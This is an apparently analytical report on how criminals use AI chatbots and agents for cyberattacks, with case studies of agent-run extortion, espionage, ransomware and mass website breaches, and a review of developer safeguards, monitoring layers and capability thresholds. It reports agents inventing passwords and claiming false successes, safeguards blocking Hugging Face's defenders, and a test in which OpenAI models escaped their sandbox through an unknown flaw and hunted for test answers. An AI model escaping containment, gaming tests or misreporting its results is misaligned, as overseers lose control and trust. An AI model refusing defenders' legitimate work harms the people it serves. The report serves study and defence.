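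This fits OpenAI's description of AI improving old methods. If 55 programs already do the job, a novice may be able to get one without AI. Writing the program was therefore probably not the limiting step, though a chatbot could still help by adapting it to a particular target or explaining why it won't run.

### What criminals tell each other

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, reached a similar view by reading what cybercriminals write to each other. They used the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They searched it for AI-related words and found 97,895 threads from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to 10 December 2025.

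The researchers used software to sort the threads by topic and studied 3,203 of them closely. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions. They chose 600 of the 3,203 threads by random sampling, with half of the sample spread across the topics. An AI model picked the other 2,603 as relevant to AI-assisted coding, but about a fifth of those had nothing to do with the subject. The model also labelled 106 threads as cases where AI helped someone overcome a barrier, but its detailed labels were nearly always wrong and the researchers didn't use them.

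Hughes and colleagues treat cybercrime as a collection of small start-ups and apply innovation theory, which studies how new technologies spread. The theory predicts that people adopt a technology slowly and in pieces, and that most experiments fail. A criminal business has to get past barriers to entry, such as the skill required, and then find a way to grow. Bottlenecks and defenders slow its growth, and eventually the market saturates, with too many criminals chasing the same money.

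They used this to imagine two futures. In the more extreme one, which they call the Stand-Alone Complex after a science-fiction series, one person runs an automated crime gang. In the milder one, "vibercrime", chatbots help more people write bad code and take part in crime, but the crime business stays much the same.

They found that even the milder scenario overstated what had happened by the end of 2025. AI hadn't noticeably lowered the skill barrier for beginners, who generally found ready-made programs more useful. People who could already program saved some time, mostly on generic coding. Forum members explained that without a rough idea of how code works, you can't tell which part broke or ask the chatbot to fix it.

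Forum users showed great interest in "dark AI", chatbots advertised as having no restrictions, but they mostly asked for free access and speculated. Hughes and colleagues saw no significant evidence of beginners using these products successfully. People claiming to be the developers of one product admitted that it was just an unrestricted chatbot and that the media had exaggerated it.

AI had made more difference to businesses that already relied on automation and earned very little from each victim or visitor, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams. But some romance scammers complained that they were losing victims to chatbots.

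Hughes and colleagues' explanation is that technical skill had stopped being the main barrier long before ChatGPT. Since the 2000s, criminals have sold each other ready-made tools and services, so a customer needs little skill. The limits on most of these businesses are administration, dealing with customers and getting the money out. In the chain model, AI improved a step that people could already buy.

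### Why the two kinds of evidence disagree

Company reports and forum studies disagree partly because they count different people. Suppose 20,000 people use AI for cybercrime and it has made 2% of them much more dangerous. A company searching for dangerous users could write several reports about those 400 people. Someone reading forum posts at random would find 49 other users for each of them, and might reasonably conclude that little had changed.

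Incentives differ as well. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies benefit from presenting small experiments as major threats, and the same caution applies to AI companies that sell products for defence. Academics aren't neutral either. Hughes and colleagues openly criticise the AI industry, and their main advice to policymakers is "don't panic".

Hughes and colleagues' conclusion also depends heavily on what forum members don't post. They argue that if AI were giving criminals real advantages, people would be selling the methods, writing guides and showing off. This is a fair argument, since forum members gain status and customers by demonstrating new tricks. But the study covers forums that are open to anyone, so it misses closed groups and people who work alone. The researchers note that successful users may keep quiet and that some communities may have moved to other platforms.

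Another problem with using forums to study delegation is that a beginner whose agent does everything has less reason to ask for help than one who follows instructions and may get stuck. If agents worked extremely well for novices, the forums might get quieter rather than fill up with success stories. Hughes and colleagues partly answer this by finding that newcomers value the company and the identity as much as the information, but that wouldn't apply to someone who only wants money.

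Despite their different headlines, both kinds of evidence suggest that in 2025 most offenders used AI to prepare familiar attacks. They conflict most clearly over agents, which hardly featured on the forums although four-fifths of Anthropic's banned accounts had misused one. But many of the account holders may have used the agent simply to write code, which forum members would probably have regarded as ordinary AI-assisted programming.

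### Whether later evidence changes the picture

The forum data end in December 2025, just as the period covered by Anthropic's September report begins. Models improved a lot after that. An agent solved all of RAND's hacking challenges in April 2026, and Google and Anthropic both reported more automated attacks that year. Hughes and colleagues had allowed for this, writing that a major innovation might spread beyond its niche in 2026 and that new criminal markets would probably appear once ordinary companies managed to automate work with agents.

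Their finding still looks sound for open forums up to the end of 2025, but it is a poor guide to late 2026. The later evidence shows that a few people can now run operations that used to need a team, but not yet that large numbers of beginners are doing so. Verizon's figures don't resolve this, because its 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025.

Academic researchers can license the forum collection, so they could repeat the study with threads from 2026. If agents are bringing in many newcomers, the threads should contain more guides for beginners, more agent software for sale and more complaints about amateurs from long-time members. If the forums have gone quiet, researchers will need data from victims to find out whether newcomers gave up or no longer need to ask for help there.

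## Case reports of attacks carried out with AI agents

Case reports cover fewer offenders than forum posts and lists of banned accounts do, but in more detail, often enough to separate what an agent did from what its operator did. Some come from AI companies' own records. Security researchers write others after finding an attacker's logs, which tends to happen when the attacker is careless.

### An extortionist and a ransomware seller

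In the summer of 2025, a criminal used Anthropic's coding agent to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it unless they paid. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The agent looked for vulnerable systems, helped break into networks, chose which data to take, studied the victims' finances to set the ransoms and wrote the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to about $500,000. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone paid.

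The extortionist probably wasn't a beginner. They directed the operation and gave the agent written guidance on the methods they preferred, which takes some knowledge. Anthropic mainly concludes that one operator could have the impact of a whole criminal team, so the agent mostly replaced labour.

The same report describes someone in Britain who seems to have had much less skill. From at least January 2025, this person used criminal forums to sell ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, for $400 to $1,200 a package. Anthropic judged the software capable, although the seller apparently couldn't write the difficult parts or fix faults without Claude. The seller told Claude what to build, then advertised and distributed the result. Anthropic banned the account but doesn't say how many people bought the software.

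Anthropic inferred the seller's lack of skill from the seller's requests, and requests can be misleading. If the inference is right, a novice produced something that used to require a specialist. A single seller can also supply many buyers who never use AI themselves. But Hughes and colleagues found that criminals could already buy ready-made programs, so it isn't clear that one more seller made much difference.

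A third case in the report is fraud rather than an attack, but it may be the best evidence of the three that unskilled people can finish difficult work. North Korean operatives used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs at Western companies. North Korea used to train such workers for years, but these operatives apparently couldn't write basic code or a professional email without help. Their employers accepted their work anyway. They mostly asked for ordinary programming help, as the choir secretary would, and they often got it one step at a time.

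### The espionage campaign of 2025

The operators of the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 were clearly skilled. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators targeted about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

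People chose the targets and built the agent software. The agent then examined the victims' systems, found weaknesses, stole data and sorted it by value. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people had to make perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. The agent sometimes invented passwords or claimed to have found secrets that were already public, so somebody had to check its findings.

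If AI does 80% of the work, operators can run five campaigns in the time one used to take, and if it does 90%, they can run ten. That is a large gain for a team that can do the remaining 10% to 20%, but it may not help a novice at all, because that remainder included building the software that made the agent useful. Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups could now "potentially" carry out such attacks. This case doesn't show that they could, although agent software that anyone can download has since removed one of the obstacles.

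The percentage of the work done by AI is also a poor measure of autonomy. Between December 2025 and February 2026, one hacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies with the help of Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions*, citing the security firm Gambit Security, reports that the hacker wrote 1,088 prompts, which led to 5,317 commands over 34 sessions. If each prompt and each command counts as one action, AI carried out 83% of the actions, which is within Anthropic's range for the spies. But this hacker gave an instruction for about every five commands, or 32 times in an average session, rather than stating a goal and waiting for the result.

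### Fourteen companies and a résumé

The clearest case of a low-skilled attacker became public in June 2026. He had copied Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex onto someone else's server. The server's owner noticed, downloaded the attacker's whole working directory and gave it to OALABS, a security research group. It contained more than 1,000 agent sessions, including the attacker's instructions and the models' reasoning.

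According to Help Net Security, he often gave only vague orders and let Claude work out the details. The agent researched the targets, identified possible weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them, checked that it had got in and collected the data. The logs document breaches of at least 14 companies. The agent also estimated what the stolen data was worth and eventually suggested ways to make money from it, but the logs contain no evidence that he earned anything.

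His other mistakes suggest that he was inexperienced. He asked Claude to edit his résumé, which contained his full name, education and location, and he later confirmed his home internet address to the agent. The researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa. He apparently had a habit of stealing other people's installations of AI agents, so he wasn't new to crime.

This record is unusually good because researchers could read what he typed instead of guessing his skill from the damage. The case fits RAND's re-test, in which an agent with almost no supervision solved every hacking challenge, and extends that result to real companies. It also fits the prediction that a different step would become the limiting one, because once the agent could do the hacking, he still had to turn stolen data into money and avoid getting caught. He seems to have been bad at both.

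TechRadar's *Russian hacker uses multiple AI tools to break hundreds of firewalls* reports Amazon's analysis of another seemingly low-skilled attacker, who used AI to get into hundreds of badly secured firewalls, the devices that guard the edge of a network. Both cases fit the view that novices with AI are mainly a danger to neglected systems.

### The ransomware attack of June 2026

In early July 2026 the security company Sysdig reported what it called the first ransomware attack run by an AI agent. The attack took place in late June, and Sysdig named the attacker JadePuffer. The Next Web's *Researchers say an AI agent just ran a ransomware attack* (2026) described the attack as having "no human at the keyboard".

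In a ransomware attack that Sysdig documented, an AI agent did the technical work. It broke into a server, stole passwords, moved to its target, encrypted data there and wrote a ransom note. It ran more than 600 pieces of code, and once replaced a faulty one 31 seconds after it failed. But Sysdig's Michael Clark said in CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* that a person was still heavily involved. Someone had chosen the victim, set up the servers and started the operation. The agent also used a database password that it hadn't found on the victim's systems, so a person had probably obtained it in an earlier break-in.

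The attack was incompetent as extortion. The agent wiped a live database and left a note whose demand the victim could never satisfy. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), the analyst Aaron Walton says the operator looked "distinctly unskilled" because nobody had kept the keys needed to unlock the data. A victim who can't get the data back has little reason to pay. A novice may not notice that the keys are missing, because the software seems to work. It is also possible that the operator didn't care.

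Walton also thought that the note gave no Bitcoin address for payment, but Сизов (2026) says in a Ukrainian account, *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини*, that it did. Early reports suggested that several companies' models had taken part, because researchers had found access keys for them. Clark later explained that the agent had stolen those keys from the victim, so they don't show which model ran the attack. Sysdig knew of no other victims as of 6 July.

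An agent carried out the technical part of a ransomware attack from start to finish, but a person did much of the preparation. Clark concluded that the skill needed for a full ransomware operation had fallen to the cost of running an agent. That overstates the change, because the operator needed at least a victim, some servers and probably a stolen password, and may not have been able to collect a ransom.

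### More than 100 breaches for about $5,000

The largest of these campaigns began on 25 September 2026. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found about two dozen control panels that criminals had accidentally left open to the internet, and watched the criminals' agents at work. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) describes the most prolific operator, a Chinese speaker whose agents broke into websites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine manufacturer Cummins.

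The story, which Claims Journal also ran as *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), says the hacker's instructions were under 100 Chinese characters long. In about three weeks the agents tried more than 1,200 sites, mostly without further help. A successful break-in typically took around 23 hours. At that rate, a hundred break-ins done one after another would take 2,300 hours, but three weeks have only 504, so several agents must have been running at once.

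Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly 30 years, found some of the agents' techniques impressive. When the agents couldn't get into one large company's main application, they searched for related systems and, after hours of trial and error, found a subtle weakness in one. He called this more than "script kiddie stuff". The report doesn't establish how skilled the hacker was. The hacker's instructions outlined preferred tactics, so the hacker knew something about the subject, but may not have been able to do what the agents did.

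Fagerland estimated that the AI cost about $5,000, or roughly $50 per successful breach and $4 per attempt. In *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026), the computer scientist Varun Chandrasekaran argues that such prices fundamentally change the economics of hacking, because agents can run day and night at a fraction of the cost of people. The $50 leaves out servers and the hacker's own time, and a breach isn't worth anything by itself. A criminal who makes money from one breach in ten must earn $500 from it to pay for the AI, or $5,000 if only one in a hundred makes money.

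It isn't clear whether this hacker earned anything. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the agents had taken. Deere had no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information. The home appliance company SharkNinja said that the agents had reached only a separate site for product support information, and Cummins was investigating a possible attack on a site run by a supplier. Two smaller businesses confirmed that the agents had got in, but the others didn't reply. The total of more than 100 therefore depends heavily on the campaign's own records, and the agents in the 2025 espionage campaign sometimes reported successes they hadn't had. But even if a few of the claims were false, the cost per breach would still be low.

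Other criminals have profited from using agents. One of the operators Fagerland watched stole a large collection of credit card data. Gambit Security documented a separate campaign in September that breached 25 companies and took at least 600,000 card records. In October, attackers used an agent against OpenCode, an AI coding service, and got into the accounts of 1.4% of its users. Forlini reports that some of those users lost as much as $1,700.

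### Skill, decisions and scale

| Case | Operator's skill | What the person still did | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 | Unclear, probably not a beginner | Directed the operation and suggested methods | At least 17 organisations in a month |
| Ransomware seller, 2025 | Apparently low | Directed the writing and sold the software | Unknown number of buyers |
| Espionage, 2025 | High | Built the software, chose targets and made four to six decisions per campaign | About 30 targets, few breached |
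| Attacker studied by OALABS, 2026 | Low | Gave vague orders and tried to profit | At least 14 companies |
| JadePuffer, 2026 | Possibly low | Chose the victim, set up servers and probably supplied a password | One known victim by 6 July |
| Website campaign, 2026 | Unknown | Wrote a short instruction and paid for the AI | Over 1,200 sites tried, over 100 breached |

Low skill and large scale don't clearly go together in these cases. The best-documented novice breached 14 companies, while the operator who breached more than 100 may have been a novice or an expert. This weakens the popular view that anybody with $5,000 could have carried out the September campaign, though the short instructions make that view plausible.

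The number of victims is also a poor guide to harm. Stealing medical records from one hospital may do far more damage than breaking into 50 product support pages. The 2025 extortionist had fewer victims than the website hacker but took health data, financial records and government passwords. Nobody has shown that the website hacker took anything as sensitive.

People seem to have made fewer decisions in the later cases. The extortionist directed the agent throughout, the spies stepped in a few times per campaign, and the website hacker did almost nothing after the start. These were different people attacking different targets, so the sequence could partly be a coincidence, but it is also what one would expect as models improve. Anthropic describes a similar case in 2026, in which a Russian espionage operator had automated most of an operation against more than 20 organisations and stepped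 in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions.

A person still had to decide what to attack and what to do with the results. These decisions require some knowledge of crime but no programming. The extortionist had a workable plan for getting paid, but JadePuffer's operator doesn't seem to have had one. Similarly, Anthropic found that in ordinary coding sessions, users who understood the problem did better with an agent whether or not they could program.

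### The judgement of February 2026

Bengio and colleagues wrote in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, that they knew of no report of a general-purpose AI system carrying out an end-to-end cyberattack in the real world. They knew about the espionage campaign, but people had made its critical decisions. They thought autonomous attacks remained limited because AI systems couldn't reliably complete a long sequence of steps. The systems ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors without help.

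This was a fair summary at the time. The attack on the Mexican agencies, which ended that month, needed more than a thousand instructions. But Chris Anley of the security company NCC Group argues in TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* that the lack of full autonomy "doesn't remove the risk", because attackers were already using AI to find weaknesses and could carry out more attacks with less expertise.

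The judgement held for five to eight months, depending on how strictly "end-to-end" is defined. If the term covers only the technical work, JadePuffer had made the judgement out of date by early July. If it rules out a person supplying a password during the attack, the September campaign is a better candidate, since Fagerland presented it as evidence that agents can complete complex intrusions without human intervention. If it also requires that no person chose to attack anyone, the breach of the AI company Hugging Face that summer comes closest. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (UN Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) attributes that breach to agents that OpenAI was evaluating.

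The explanation has aged less badly than the judgement, but it also needs revising. JadePuffer's 31-second repair is a direct counterexample to the claim that agents can't recover from simple errors. On the other hand, the website hacker's agents failed on more than 90% of the sites they tried. (Some of those sites may have had no weakness to find, so this isn't a measure of the agents' reliability.)

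The February argument rested on the mistaken assumption that attacks would stay limited until agents became reliable. At $4 an attempt, attackers can use unreliable agents on many targets. If each attempt succeeds 8% of the time, a hacker who tries ten sites by hand can expect less than one success, while agents that try 1,200 sites would break into about 100. Reliability matters much more to a spy who needs to get into one particular ministry. The espionage campaign had about 30 chosen targets and few successes, and it couldn't make up for its failures by switching to easier targets of no intelligence value.

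### Why cases can't settle how common this is

The OALABS case shows that some low-skilled people can break into real companies with an agent. But as with the case of the Norwegian who taught himself chemistry, we can't infer from it what share of low-skilled people would succeed.

Researchers also find careless attackers more easily than careful ones. OALABS got its logs because the attacker put his agents on a server he didn't control, and Fagerland found control panels that their owners had left open. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you’ve got this* describes a much larger collection of attackers' prompt logs, which also exists because "actors make mistakes". Suppose 100 novices and 100 experts attack companies with agents, and ten novices but only one expert leave their logs exposed. Ten of the eleven published cases would then involve novices, even though novices were half of the attackers.

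Anthropic's published cases are probably skewed towards large and unusual operations. The two dozen control panels Fagerland found are closer to a count, because he did not select the most dramatic ones. However, they represent only people who used one particular piece of software and left it exposed.

Like lists of banned accounts, case reports have no comparison group, so they can't measure uplift. Nobody knows how many companies the attacker in the OALABS case would have breached with ready-made hacking tools. If he would have breached seven, his uplift was 2. His vague orders and poor judgement suggest he would have breached fewer, but unskilled attackers, known as script kiddies, were using such tools to break into computers long before AI agents existed.

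The same doubt applies to the September campaign. Anthropic notes that opportunistic hackers have long scanned the internet for systems that lack security updates and broken into them. Those older methods might also have worked against some of the 100 companies. Fagerland's example of the subtle weakness suggests they would have failed against others, but he describes that as one case among many. Investigators could partly resolve this by checking how many of the breached sites had weaknesses that older automatic tools already look for.

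## How safeguards affect misuse and legitimate use

Several of the attackers in these cases used commercial models whose developers forbid hacking, so safeguards sometimes fail. Case reports can't show how often they work, because a criminal who gives up after a refusal leaves no breach to report. Trials with novices give some idea of how much refusals hinder people, though the trials were designed to measure other things.

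### One request at a time

The simplest safeguard checks each request separately and refuses the harmful ones. This works well when the harm is apparent in the request, as with a request for ransomware, but badly when someone can combine the results of harmless requests to do harm. For example, a fake bank page needs a form, a database and a message inviting people to visit, and so does a choir's website. A filter that blocked sign-up forms would stop a few fraudsters and many more legitimate users.

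Agents make this harder because one short instruction can lead to hundreds of actions, most of them as ordinary as opening a file.

The usual response is to combine weak evidence from a whole conversation, an account's history, or the order of an agent's actions. Suppose one user in 10,000 is a criminal, and a certain kind of request is ten times as common among criminals as among other users. After one such request, the chance that the user is a criminal is still only about one in 1,000. After four independent signs of the same strength, it is about even.

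In practice, signs of misuse are rarely independent. Someone testing a company's security with its permission does nearly everything an intruder does, so watching a user for longer doesn't help much in telling the two apart. The developer needs to know who the user is or whether the company agreed to the test.

Some signs of misuse are much more informative than others. Among the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, the number of techniques an account used was only weakly correlated with its risk score (0.27). But the 54 accounts that used AI to move deeper into a victim's network averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. This comparison is slightly circular, since the score partly reflects consequences. Still, it is a reason to look for when someone moves from preparing an attack to carrying it out, rather than count suspicious requests. Anthropic is developing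 ways to detect agents that carry out many steps by themselves.

Developers also combine several safeguards. The version history of Anthropic's safety policy (2026) includes an October 2024 plan with four layers: access rules that depend on the user, filters that check requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response when someone finds a way past the other three.

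One reason for the slower layer is that criminals are rare, so even an accurate monitor's alarms are mostly false. Suppose 100 of a million users are criminals, and a monitor flags 99% of them and 1% of everybody else. It flags 99 criminals and 9,999 innocent people. If a second check is equally accurate and its mistakes are independent of the first's, 98 criminals and 100 innocent people remain, few enough for staff to investigate. Anthropic's plan used two checks in this way, with a cheap model scanning everything and a stronger one examining whatever looked suspicious.

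With slower monitoring, the user may have finished before anyone looks. This is less of a problem for a long project than for a single question.

### Refusals in the two trials

In RAND's trial of hacking exercises, half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, according to Aguirre and colleagues. Of those, 40%, or roughly 16 people, needed three or more follow-ups, which made them less efficient. This group was about a fifth of everyone with AI.

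Refusals slowed some participants down, but we can't tell from the trial whether they stopped anyone from finishing. To find out, researchers would have to give some participants, chosen at random, the same models without refusals. A delay could matter more to novices than to experts, because novices gained most at the start of each exercise, and a beginner who gets a refusal in the first ten minutes may well give up. The exercises were authorised, so the same figures also give a rough measure of how much refusals delay students of computer security.

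The biology experiment by Zhang and colleagues seems to show much weaker safeguards. In the abstract, they write that 89.6% of participants with AI reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information. In the body of the paper, they write that 89.6% gave "no indication of difficulty overcoming safeguards" in their written responses. The second claim is more cautious, because the 89.6% includes anyone who never mentioned safeguards, whether they got past a refusal easily or were never refused.

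Zhang and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that current safety techniques hardly reduce dangerous use of AI in biology. Participants were answering test questions, which look less alarming than a request for help with a weapon. Also, only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, which came out halfway through the study with stricter protections than Anthropic's earlier models. The result is good evidence that the safeguards of mid-2025 seldom hindered novices asking this kind of question, but weak evidence about today's filters.

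They also suggest that a plausible but wrong answer might deter misuse better than a refusal, because a refusal is easy to recognise and may send a determined person elsewhere. They give no figures to support this, and giving false answers would be a terrible way to treat legitimate users. A scientist given a false answer, unlike one who is refused, wouldn't know to look elsewhere and may waste weeks on it or hurt someone. Monitors flag innocent people so often that most of those given false answers would be innocent.

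### Thresholds based on novices

Developers add stronger safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of ability, and for biological and chemical weapons they mostly define that level by who the model could help. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls the level "High" capability, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes it as one of several capability thresholds, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) uses the term "critical capability levels".

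| Developer | Who the model could help | How much |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Enough to create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significant help with known weapons |
| Google DeepMind | Groups with low to medium resources | Enough to add to the harm expected on a severe scale |

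The novices described in OpenAI's threshold know more than those in most trials. A trial in which philosophy graduates answer virology questions with a chatbot could therefore find no uplift even if the model had crossed the threshold for biology students. Google DeepMind's wording refers to resources rather than skill, and the two don't always go together, since a rich group may have no scientists.

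OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline is a sensible choice because it captures a large total increase even when each step is small. But the baseline gets harder to use each year as AI becomes part of ordinary search.

None of these definitions gives a number. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of OpenAI's rules, points out that the biological threshold could refer to enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Among a million people with basic training, that is the difference between 100 people and a million. Companies have dealt with this vagueness by treating a model as having crossed a threshold when they couldn't rule it out.

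OpenAI's thresholds for hacking are based on autonomy instead. A model reaches "High" if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the model, released in March, as the company's first general-purpose model with protections for this level. A model reaches the next level, "Critical", if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

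This difference fits the evidence. In biology, a person still has to do the work, so what matters is how much the model helps that person. In hacking, an agent can do nearly all the work, and a definition based on novices would miss an expert who used the agent to attack a thousand targets at once.

In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in a forthcoming model, Astra. It responded by using isolated test environments, restricting access to networks and tools, and monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It also paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet these requirements.

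### Restricted releases and verified access

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from public release because of its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their software first. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model.

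Passing a request to a weaker model is a compromise between answering and refusing. A legitimate user misjudged by the filter still gets some help, but so does a criminal. Suppose the strong model succeeds at a task 60% of the time and the weak one 30%. Refusing lowers the success rate by 60 points for both kinds of user, while passing the request on lowers it by 30. If criminals could get an equally good weak model elsewhere, refusing would prevent no more crime than passing the request on, but it would inconvenience legitimate users who don't switch to that other model.

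For security professionals, the main alternative is verified access, in which the developer relaxes some safeguards for users who prove who they are and what the work is for. Anthropic uses its Cyber Verification Program to handle riskier requests that both attackers and defenders make, and it blocks requests such as building ransomware. OpenAI has a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

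Verification lets the developer establish who the user is, which monitoring can't do. It suits a security company with a registered address and a list of clients, but works less well for an independent researcher or a small charity. It also only helps people who applied before they needed it.

### The Hugging Face case

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests. The requests contained large numbers of real attack commands, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

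Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. Staff used it to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work they say usually takes days. Hugging Face also avoided sending the stolen passwords in the records to another company. It didn't name the models that had blocked it, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

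Hugging Face didn't know at the time who was behind the attack. Five days after Hugging Face's report, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agent had been running on OpenAI's models. The company had been testing the models' hacking ability with reduced refusals, and the models had escaped the test environment and searched for the answers to the test.

In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, the security executive Randolph Barr points out that the attacking agent had no restrictions, while safeguards blocked the defenders' own work. The case is good evidence that safeguards can hinder defenders while they respond to an attack. It is not evidence that criminals get past safeguards easily, because the agent's developer had removed its restrictions for a test.

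The disruption in this case was probably modest because Hugging Face had expert staff, powerful computers and an alternative model, though it hasn't reported how much time it lost. A hospital with two IT staff would have been in much more trouble. After the emergency, OpenAI added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access programme, which should prevent a repeat with OpenAI's models. Hugging Face advises other companies to have a capable model ready on their own computers, but says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

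### The dispute over open weights

The programmer Simon Willison considers the case the strongest evidence so far that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. People can also adapt open-weight models to their own needs and keep their data private, and no company can change or withdraw the model they rely on.

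The objection is that the developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw it from criminals either. Papadatos, a critic of Delangue quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, calls the argument that these models help defenders overstated because attackers adapt faster. A ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, while a hospital needs longer to change its defenses.

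How much this matters depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the lag at four to seven months. On self-contained hacking exercises, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On simulated company networks, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier, although AISI considers that weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than exercises. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a different measure and reached a similar estimate for a later model, GLM-5.3.

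A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. If the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a model four to seven months behind can complete tasks between about a third and just over half as long as the leading models can. So AISI's estimate is compatible with the view of CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, that GLM-5.2 was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

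The comparison with the best model matters little, though, to somebody attacking a neglected network. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the two models that solved all of RAND's challenges in April 2026. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released that June, matched it on AISI's exercises, so an open-weight model probably could have done about as well on RAND's challenges by the summer.

One possible safeguard is to make the model worse at hacking before releasing it. In October the Chinese developer Moonshot said it had done this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by cutting hacking data (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the model matched Anthropic's Mythos 5, from June, on three new simulated networks, although neither completed AISI's hardest one. Kimi might have been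 even better without the cuts, but it is still a very capable hacking model that anyone can download.

Moonshot released Kimi's weights in November, five months after Mythos 5 and seven after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. Restricting a closed model therefore seems to give defenders about half a year. This helps if they use the time to repair software, but does little for organisations that take longer than that to install updates.

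The case for open weights is strongest where defenders can use the same ability to protect themselves, as they can in computer security. It is weaker in biology, where a model that helped someone make a virus wouldn't give everybody else a quick way to become immune. AISI warns that its estimate of the lag applies only to hacking.

### Limits on autonomy and limits outside the model

A developer can restrict what an agent may do instead of what a model will discuss. The developer can require approval for certain actions, limit which files and systems the agent can reach, and log everything the agent does. Other controls are independent of the model and apply to a step of the task that the attacker can't avoid.

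| Measure | Step it makes harder | Who has to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Carrying out many steps quickly | The agent's user |
| Limits on the agent's permissions | Reaching systems outside the task | The agent's user or developer |
| The developer's logs | Repeating an attack from the same account | The developer |
| Access controls on a network | Spreading after the first break-in | The potential victim |
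| Logs and alerts on a network | Staying inside unnoticed | The potential victim |
| Security updates | Getting in | Software makers and owners |
| Screening of DNA orders | Obtaining materials | Companies that sell DNA |

The last column matters most for deliberate misuse. Criminals won't restrain their own agents, so safeguards that rely on the user mainly prevent accidents, such as an agent deleting a choir's membership list.

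Permissions and logs work much better when the potential victim controls them. Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion because its own monitoring system used AI to connect separate warning signs. The agent had still moved between several groups of the company's computers over a weekend. Afterwards, the company tightened its access controls and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. These measures don't depend on which model the attacker uses or whether that model has safeguards.

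A developer's attempt to isolate its models can also fail. OpenAI's test environment was supposed to keep its models off the internet, but they got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Strong agents are the most likely to find such flaws.

Security updates remove the weakness itself. In the September campaign against company websites, each of the roughly 100 break-ins cost about $50. If the owners of half the sites had fixed the weakness first, the same spending would have produced 50 breaches at $100 each. That would halve the damage, but the campaign would still make financial sense for the attacker. This also assumes that a fix existed, which isn't true of an undiscovered flaw in custom software. Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to keep repairing known flaws, and an agent can help with that work too.

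DNA screening applies when someone orders materials. Companies that make DNA to order compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. In the chain model, if screening cuts the chance of obtaining a necessary material from 50% to 5%, the chance of finishing also falls to a tenth of what it was, however good the advice on every other step. Most researchers order harmless sequences, so screening hinders them much less than a model that refuses to discuss virology would.

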